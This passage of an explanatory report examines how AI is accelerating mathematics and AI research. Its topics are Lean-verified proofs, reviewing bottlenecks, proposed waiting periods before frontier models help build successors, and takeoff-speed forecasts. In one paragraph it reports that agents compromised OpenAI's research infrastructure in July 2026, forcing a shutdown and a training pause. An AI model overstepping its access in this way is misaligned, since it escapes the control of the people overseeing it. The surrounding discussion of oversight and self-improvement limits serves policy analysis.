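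OpenAI announced two other results that day. One disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis. Although this proof was also in Lean, the company asked three experts to lead the work of examining and explaining it, including Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had helped to propose the hypothesis. The other result concerned the theory of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI asked a group of eminent physicists to vet it, and anyone who wants to rely on it has to wait for them.

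In early November, a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. Keller and Klein had thought they had proved the conjecture in 2019. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The new proof had a Lean certificate, so its correctness did not depend on somebody like Ivanishvili finding time to look for a flaw. Aaronson reported that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it.

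### How many problems have fallen

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) measured the overall pace by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and counting how many of them had been resolved by people or AIs. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results that included the Riemann hypothesis. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent annual rate is about 16 times as high.

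Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Machine checking would matter less if AI had mostly been finding counterexamples, because people can often check those easily by hand.

The count measures throughput, and AI companies can work on many problems at once, so it doesn't show how quickly one discovery leads to the next. Some of the problems are also connected. The proof of local smoothing, for example, settled two other famous conjectures. Still, few of the 32 solutions could have passed journal review within six months, so mathematicians who waited for referees would have seen hardly any of this progress.

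### Results without a certificate

Referees, or at least careful readers, still matter for proofs that nobody has formalised. On 6 October OpenAI released 719 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems. It had formalised the main results of 300 manuscripts, or about 42% (Signal Desk, *‘Pure insanity’*, 2026). Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI also warned in the release that some unformalised results "could have issues" (Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

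If each of the 419 manuscripts without a formal proof took a specialist two weeks to referee, the whole set would take about 16 years of work. A hundred specialists could do it in two months, but few people know enough about any one of these topics, and those who do have other papers to read. Formalising these manuscripts' proofs would probably be quicker.

Computer-science conferences face the same problem on a larger scale, because submissions have grown faster than the number of qualified reviewers. Most of the papers report experiments that Lean can't check. Authors can post these papers online too, so a slow decision delays the next project mainly when readers won't build on a result until a referee approves it, or when the author needs the publication to get a job or grant.

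### Understanding, credit and new problems

A referee does more than look for errors. Henry Yuen, a quantum computing theorist, found that one of OpenAI's proofs explained routine setup at length but introduced the central idea deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. He wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the Lean version didn't help him understand why the proof works. Huiberts, in *Community and Company*, argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are well known, and that OpenAI's October manuscripts set the literature back by neglecting this.

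Whether slow understanding delays the next result depends on who will find it, a person or an AI. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, some of practical value. They have to read the papers first, and according to Signal Desk's headline, making sense of them will take years. An AI can use a theorem before anyone understands it. New proofs of major conjectures kept appearing in late October, November and December, while people were still reading the 6 October release. But these proofs mostly solved separate problems, so they are weaker evidence about a long chain of discoveries in which a human insight might be needed along the way.

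AI may also run short of good problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems, according to Leech and colleagues, and the results it released took an average of about three hours of computing each. A company that can try a field's whole list of problems at once will soon need new ones. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Simon Willison, warns that the supply of fruitful open problems is "being mined in a non-renewable fashion". In March 2026, Tao and OpenAI's Mark Chen agreed that frontier research still depended on people to set its goals, according to a summary from OpenAI. AI has become much better at mathematics since then, but proving a statement is a different skill from judging whether it is worth proving.

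Mathematicians may become less willing to share their best questions. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, calls an open problem list "a bullseye painted on your field". Disputes over credit add to this reluctance. When OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, outside mathematicians had unpublished work on the same subject. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the central worry was whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. A month earlier, a mathematician had complained to Scientific American that OpenAI, in publicizing another result, overlooked two recent papers that had laid the groundwork for it. Lean can't determine who deserves credit. If researchers respond by working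 in secret, they will have to wait longer to learn from one another, even though they can check each other's proofs immediately.

### Why laboratories still have to wait

Outside mathematics, AI's output is harder to check. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of researchers in the survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The survey may overrepresent frequent AI users because it recruited through online panels.

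Mihai Codreanu, a lead author of the study, told Hall that researchers can use formal rules to check a proof, but have to make a protein and test it in a living system to learn whether a prediction about it is right. Robots can do some of this work. James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories at Stanford, says they are still limited mostly to chemistry. He says animal experiments are much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

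A better checker wouldn't remove this wait, because nobody can derive what a protein does in a cell from the axioms of mathematics. A simulation might predict it, but scientists would first have to compare the simulation with real experiments, much as drug companies have to validate a surrogate measure in clinical trials. Accepting a biology paper within an hour of submission would shorten the wait for the journal's reply, but not the time the cells took to grow.

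Mathematics suggests that a project can remove an external wait altogether only when a test that others trust can replace the outsider's judgement. Mathematicians had agreed on what counts as a proof long before AI could write one, and many of them already trusted Lean. Some of the people who would otherwise check the proofs are now asking for machine checking. According to Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, an advisory group of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton has asked AI companies to formalise any proof that people don't understand.

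A water utility could similarly automate part of its review by publishing a program that checks whether a pump's design meets the utility's rules on pressure and flow. Firms could run the program as often as they liked, but it would save a round of review only if the utility's engineers accepted the result without repeating the calculation. They would probably still want to test the pump in the tank for six days.

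## AI laboratories: which steps depend on outsiders

The companies whose models found these proofs also use the models to build better ones. Outsiders delay this work much less than they delay the development of a pump or a drug, because a company's new model can start helping its researchers on the day training ends, before anyone outside has seen it.

### How one model leads to the next

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the steps involved in improving a model. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add whatever worked to a core training run. Such a run has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), it attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

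Most of the steps that the next model has to wait for happen inside the company:

| Step | Outsiders involved | Must the next model wait for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | none | yes |
| Code | none | yes |
| Small experiments | suppliers of chips and power | yes |
| Large training run | suppliers of chips and power | yes |
| Human-made data | contractors and experts | sometimes |
| The company's safety tests | none | if the company makes them a condition |
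| Outside evaluation | evaluators such as METR | usually not |
| Release | governments and business customers | no |
| User feedback | customers | no, though it may help |

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) mentions outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. This is machine time, so it counts as physical duration. Suppliers affect it only indirectly. Chips and grid connections can take months or years to get, but a company doesn't order new ones for each model. Deliveries determine how many experiments it can run at once and how large they can be, but a late delivery doesn't stop work the way a missing motor stops work on a pump.

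AI laboratories are most likely to face a routine wait for outsiders when they need human-made data. Companies pay outside experts to write example answers and grade the model's answers, which can take days or weeks. But a company can order much of this work in advance, and it doesn't need human graders for mathematics or code that a program can check.

AI companies depend less on customer feedback than other software companies do, because their own researchers use their products heavily. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day. A company can therefore have its own staff try out a model meant for AI research, but it would still have to wait for customers to try a product meant for other work, such as an invoicing assistant for hospital accountants.

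Agents have also shortened some waits between colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Fewer researchers asked for help in one of the main internal support channels.

Outside evaluation mostly affects the release of models to customers. For example, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of GPT-5 before release, for which OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model. An evaluation like this can delay a release if the company agrees to wait for the result, but it doesn't by itself stop the company's researchers from using the model.

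### What OpenAI counted

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day a person worked. The ratio had been below one before June. It measures running time, so eight hours spent on a hopeless approach count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably lag behind such figures because research has many possible bottlenecks. It named computing capacity and the tasks that are hardest to automate. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had far more computing capacity than in 2025, which would have raised the number anyway.

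Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks that they completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An agent may therefore have to wait for an answer, but the answer would come from a researcher in the same company.

The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If a project needs three such tasks in a row, and success on one doesn't affect the others, agents would complete all three without help only about 10% of the time.

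In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. Agents handle training runs best, but they can shorten this step only a little. An agent that monitors a run saves a researcher from having to watch it, and stopping a bad run early saves machine time, but a good run takes as long as before.

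None of these figures measures time spent waiting for outsiders. They are consistent with the company's own people and machines determining how fast work proceeds, but they would look much the same if the company also waited a long time for permission before each release.

### Loss and capability

The most dramatic figure comes from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR of data that OpenAI had published. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A related measure, *perplexity*, is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between.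 If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

This doesn't mean that AI research became seven times faster. Pretraining loss doesn't account for RL (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of RL (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Broader capability indices don't show the sudden change that the loss data do. One hypothesis from METR is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which loss doesn't capture (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

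Some of the fall in loss may also have been a one-off. gw argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem in early 2026, and then applied the research it had accumulated in the meantime to much larger runs. If so, AI help with research explains little of the change. This explanation fits the timing, but it relies partly on guesses about which models share the same pretraining.

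The loss data also can't reveal a constant delay caused by waiting for outsiders. Cotra and Denain plot each model by its release date, so if every release had come 30 days late, all the points would move 30 days to the right and the slope would be the same. The data do show that any waits OpenAI faced did not prevent its models from improving faster.

### How much faster the whole process has become

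METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring the speed of the whole process. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year, and AI is probably the main reason they are still improving at this pace. The measurement comes from an internal version of a capability index. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speedup AI caused.

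Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so the growth rates of the two add. If each normally supplies half the growth, and computing keeps growing as before, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speedup in efficiency. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same experiments takes 3² = 9 times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times. The easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is a factor of ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

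If this is right, researchers who work ten times faster make progress only twice as fast. Amdahl's law would give the same result if about 44% of the original lead time had not sped up at all, and progress could then never be more than 2.25 times as fast. Cotra's model has no ceiling, because extra labour can always get a little more out of the same experiments. A hundred times as much labour would let researchers discover better methods ten times faster, at least at first. In both calculations, experiments and computing cause the lag, rather than waiting for outsiders to reply.

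Kwa reached a lower estimate in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The extra code may be less valuable than the old. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and every project still needed the same mix of code and other work, instant coding could at most double the number of projects and therefore the amount of code. An eightfold increase suggests that people now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write before.

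The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI help caused Anthropic's acceleration at all. In 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to help much, OpenAI introduced large-scale RL and its models began to improve about twice as fast. Anthropic's models had a similar change of pace in late 2025, so Anthropic may have adopted the same technique a year later. METR has seen evidence that nostalgebraist has not, but it is reasonable to be unsure while that evidence is redacted.

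### Experiments as the bottleneck

Before AI agents were good enough to test it, researchers expected experiments to limit the speedup. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined that 30 digital copies replaced each member of staff, and that each copy thought 30 times faster than a person. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking, while its computing capacity grew at the usual rate.

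The interviewees guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. By Amdahl's law, that would mean about a half to a twentieth of the original lead time didn't speed up. Most interviewees named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said experiments were already waiting for machines.

AI should speed up small experiments more than large ones, because writing code takes up most of the time in a small experiment. But a small experiment may not predict what happens at scale. One interviewee gave the example of training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. Interviewees disagreed about how much it would help to choose experiments better. Some thought people already choose well, while others expected large gains from AI copies that had read the entire literature.

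One researcher said that AI for robotics, protein folding or fusion reactors needs real-world data, which would arrive very slowly compared with the speed of thought. The researcher suggested using the extra thinking to design laboratories that give faster physical feedback.

The numerical estimate is weakly supported because it comes from five people recruited through professional contacts, and the range they gave is wide. The scenario also left out most outsiders because it covered research inside one company. The interviews therefore support the view that machines limit the internal research loop, but provide little evidence about regulators or customers.

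### What happened when OpenAI paused

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service it used for training, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This was an internal safety wait, since no outsider had to approve the restart, but the records show what a company does with its machines when it can't use them as planned.

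On 7 August OpenAI restricted its Astra model further, after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

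OpenAI's researchers found other uses for the machines while they waited, so a rule that blocks one model for 60 days would set the company's research back by less than 60 days. However, experiments on an older model are not a perfect substitute for experiments on the newest one, and the total doesn't measure how useful they were.

### Government access before release

A US executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has gone further in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

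A wait before release need not slow a company's use of each model to build the next. Suppose a model finishes training on 1 March. That day, the company can put it to work on a successor and give officials access. Customers get the model on 31 March. If the successor takes 30 days to build, it is ready the same day. The company still builds twelve generations a year, with the public always one generation behind.

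The delay does have an indirect effect, because releasing a model later also delays the revenue the company needs to buy chips. For a 30-day delay, this effect is probably small unless a rival releases a better model in the meantime.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive lists five principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026). One is a speed limit to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. AI companies already use models to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, so the law would have to draw a line somewhere between these uses and full automation.

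Amodei suggests a legal minimum waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which labs could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

The proposal would still allow the company to offer the model to customers. Those customers might include rival laboratories, so the rule would presumably also have to stop those laboratories from using the model for their own research.

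If each model has to help build the next, the number of generations in a year is at most

365 / (build time + wait),

with both times in days. This gives:

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | no limit | 26 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 105 days | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The bottom row uses the middle of the three-to-four-month estimate for a large training run, and a 60-day wait there cuts the number of generations by about a third. If AI reduced the build time to 30 days, the same wait would cut it by two-thirds. The rule would therefore have the most effect when a company can build models very quickly, which is the situation it is meant for.

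The formula includes only the longest chain of models in which each helped build the next. A company could build other models during the wait, with help from older ones. If each build took 30 days and each wait took 60, the company could start a new model every month and still finish twelve a year, as many as it would without the wait. But each would be built with help from a model finished 60 days before work began, so feedback from one model to the next would take three times as long.

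The wait also doesn't limit how much better each generation is. Suppose a company without a wait builds twelve generations a year, each 10% better than the last on some measure. After a year its models are 1.1¹², or about 3.1, times better. If the wait cut that to four generations, a 10% gain in each would make the models only 1.5 times better. But if the company used the longer gaps to run more experiments and made each generation 33% better, its models would again be about 3.1 times better after a year. The actual improvement would probably fall between these two figures, because researchers can keep working during the wait, but without their best AI assistant.

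Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into better capabilities. The company also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

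Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much these waits would delay the full automation of AI research. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay it by about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout. The six-week delay to pretraining would delay it by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime and the delayed run can use whatever it finds, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait may also be too high, because it assumes the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models. A company might avoid the wait by improving its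 models in many small steps.

### The arguments over waiting

The main argument for such waits is that safety work needs time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that preceded the proposal, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. OpenAI likewise says it can't assume that alignment and safety will keep pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

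A waiting period would also give outside evaluators time to finish before a model starts to influence its successors. The 42-day project that METR sketched would fit into a 60-day wait, but not into Anthropic's 14 days. Since the company would have to wait anyway, an evaluation that finished within that period wouldn't slow the loop any further.

Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks 60 to 90 days is too short. He would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down. Lifland partly agrees about the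 lead, but thinks it is far shorter than the many years needed to make the risks very small.

Other critics distrust the source of the proposal. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had raised a similar concern about the September essay. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

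The charge fits some of Amodei's principles better than others. Risk assessments and audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they could protect the leaders from competition. A waiting period slows the leader most, because it keeps the leader's researchers from using their strongest model while a rival a few months behind carries on. The leader could still benefit if it helped decide which models count as significantly more capable.

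Laboratories can also get around a limit on one stage of development by improving another. Pachocki has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic replied that this would encourage laboratories to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the time to find better training methods. A waiting period that applied only to newly pretrained models would have the same weakness, since o3 greatly improved on GPT-4o without a lower pretraining loss.

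A required wait before internal use would also be harder to enforce than a rule about releases. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but outsiders can't see which model its researchers are using. Amodei wants the law to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They could check whether a company was observing the wait, but the public would learn the details only if the company couldn't redact them. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence.

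## What the waits imply for forecasts of AI takeoff speed

Forecasters disagree about *takeoff speed*, meaning how quickly AI will go from roughly human ability in AI research to far beyond it. Some expect this to take a year or two, and others expect it to take decades, if it happens at all. Much of the disagreement is about which research steps will stay slow when AI does the rest, and whether those steps involve people outside the laboratory.

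The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its forecasters estimated how long people would need to reach each of several milestones without AI help or additional computing power. They then shortened these times by a *progress multiplier*, the number of times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. The blogger Steve Newman summarises their median estimates in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*:

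| Milestone | What the AI can do | Years people would need from the previous milestone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | all the coding of an AI company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply | starting point | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply | 3.4 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 19 | 250 |
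| Artificial superintelligence | every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 95 | 2,000 |

People would need about 117 years to get from the first milestone to the last. If research in each stage runs at that stage's starting multiplier, the same progress takes 3.4/5 + 19/25 + 95/250 = 1.8 years, or less if the multiplier rises during a stage. Many of the inputs are educated guesses. For example, the 95-year figure rests partly on a guess about how much harder it is to be superhuman at every cognitive task than at AI research alone.

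By Amdahl's law, multipliers this large leave very little room for anything slow:

| Progress multiplier | Largest share of the original time that can stay unaccelerated | What that leaves from a year of research |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 73 days |
| 25 | 4% | 15 days |
| 250 | 0.4% | 35 hours |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 4 hours |

The real requirement is stricter, because these shares hold only if everything else takes no time. If each year's worth of progress included one ten-day wait for an outsider, the multiplier could not exceed 36.5. If it included a large 105-day training run, the limit would be about 3.5.

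A wait that happens only once matters much less than one that recurs. A commenter on Newman's article imagined that AI could make its discoveries on small models and then need only one or two large training runs. Two runs would add seven months to the 1.8 years.

### Whether AI would leave any research task slow

Newman objected that AI research includes far more than designing and running experiments. Somebody also has to collect and clean data, write evaluations, manage training runs and check models for safety, and some of this will be harder to automate than the rest. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI gives little help with ten of them. If each of the ten takes up 0.1% of the work, they total 1%, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

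*AI 2027* anticipated an objection of this kind. The example is an AI that is much better than people at choosing experiments but no faster at implementing them, in a laboratory where implementation takes half of researchers' time. If the AI only made the choices faster, research could at most double in speed. But if it chose so well that a tenth as many experiments were enough, implementation would take 5% of the original time, and research could go 20 times faster. The pump firm gains in the same way when the utility approves its second version instead of its fourth.

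Newman doubted that choosing experiments better would work for every slow activity. It doesn't help much, for instance, if the laboratory has no good way to judge a model's creative writing. Newman also expected AI to learn to choose experiments well after it learned to implement them. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, disagreed, and later evidence supports him. In the TasteVal tests, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert. But the forecast requires a far larger reduction. If implementation took up half the time and got no faster, a multiplier of 250 would require AI to manage with 1/125 as many experiments.

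Another commenter pointed out that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher can, by definition, do the whole job of the best human researcher, so it never has to wait for people to do research tasks. The forecast also assumes the AI works about 30 times faster than a person. Even if it were only as good as people at Newman's ten stubborn activities, it would finish them 30 times faster, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000.

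Newman conceded that the argument from Amdahl's law had depended mostly on this misunderstanding. He still thought that AI would take longer to get from superhuman coding to superhuman research than the forecast allowed, or that superhuman coders would speed up research by less than a factor of five. Cotra's estimate of a two- to threefold speedup at Anthropic is still below that first multiplier, and it provides little evidence about whether a 250-fold speedup is possible.

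The commenter's argument applies only to work that doesn't have to wait for anything outside the AI. Experiments still need machine time, so the commenter saw computing power as the real constraint, and guessed that much better researchers could get over 100 times as much out of it. The commenter reasoned that the best researcher at an AI company uses computing power perhaps ten times as well as the median one, and that a superintelligent researcher would be ahead of the best by twice that gap. The estimate is an extrapolation, because no one has seen a researcher that good. Even this commenter expected a slower takeoff than the one in *AI 2027*.

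The exchange didn't settle how to treat steps that no researcher performs. Lifland said the multiplier covers what researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to make AI better at AI research. He was inclined to leave out other people's work, and the main example he could think of was data collection. Another commenter mentioned the technicians who replace failed chips and cables during training runs. If a contractor takes two weeks to supply expert answers, an AI that thinks 30 times faster than a person waits the equivalent of 14 months. It could do other work in that time, but the answers would arrive no sooner.

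### Weak links

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to describe how easily one input can replace another. If an input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, and firms respond by using 0.3% less of it relative to the other, the elasticity is 0.3. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are poor substitutes. For example, a pump firm can't make up for a missing motor with better software, however cheap the software becomes.

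Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of economic growth on this idea. In its simplest form, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

Y = (Y₁^r + Y₂^r + …)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ,

where σ is the elasticity. Take two tasks that each produce 1 unit. If σ is 0.5, r is −1, and total output is 1/(1/1 + 1/1) = 0.5. Now suppose AI raises the first task's output to a million. Total output becomes 1/(0.000001 + 1), which is just under 1. It has doubled, and it can't rise any further until the second task improves. If the tasks were good substitutes, with σ at 2, the same change would raise total output from 4 to about a million.

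With σ at 0.5, the formula works like Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". If a group of tasks accounts for a share s of costs and AI makes them infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

This gives:

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
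| Half of all paid work, a third of the economy | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% of the economy | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ, based mainly on studies of how easily machines replace workers in general. They also cite computers, whose share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. But the results in the table depend heavily on σ, and the evidence comes from machines that could do only a few kinds of work.

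In the full model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with no acceleration. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, even infinite productivity at the rest would raise output only 3.6-fold.

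These projections rely on an uncertain estimate of the past rate of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate when firms had automated them. From these estimates, they calculate that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT's estimated rate of automation is twice the true rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

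Benjamin Jones, a different economist, applies the same reasoning to research. In his model, if infinitely capable AI takes over a quarter of the tasks human researchers do, progress becomes at most four times as fast. If it takes over 90%, progress becomes at most 225 times as fast. By the same formula, *AI 2027*'s multiplier of 2,000 would require AI to take over about 97% of the tasks, whereas Amdahl's law would require eliminating 99.95% of the original time.

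The model requires less automation than Amdahl's law for the same speedup because the laboratory can move money to the remaining human tasks. The tasks left to humans at 97% automation originally took about 2.2% of the budget, so the laboratory can spend 45 times as much on them, which is assumed to get them done 45 times faster. Extra money can't speed up a regulator's review, so Amdahl's stricter figure is the better guide for waits on outside people.

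Benjamin Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields in which research inputs were poor substitutes for one another, typically with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5. The estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. He also notes that a computer takes a minute to do a calculation for a large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

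In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's paper for leaving out much of what makes AI different. Their model spreads new ideas over all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. It also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers can grow much faster than the human population. Coey admits that suggesting such additions is easier than building a model with them.

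These criticisms are strongest when a weak link is a task that AI could learn. A company can use research to speed up a slow simulation, but to shorten a three-day legal notice period, it would still have to persuade somebody to change the law.

The most important elasticity for AI research may be the one between researchers and computing power. If it is well below 1, millions of AI researchers sharing the same chips would soon run out of useful things to do. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

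### How many researchers can work at once

Even with enough chips, a laboratory may not be able to divide its research among all its AI researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times.

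In most growth models, each extra researcher speeds up progress by less than the last, but enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls *parallelisation technology*. A simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at the same time would raise it, as would software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

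What happens after AI automates research depends on how quickly this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, progress accelerates as the usual models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

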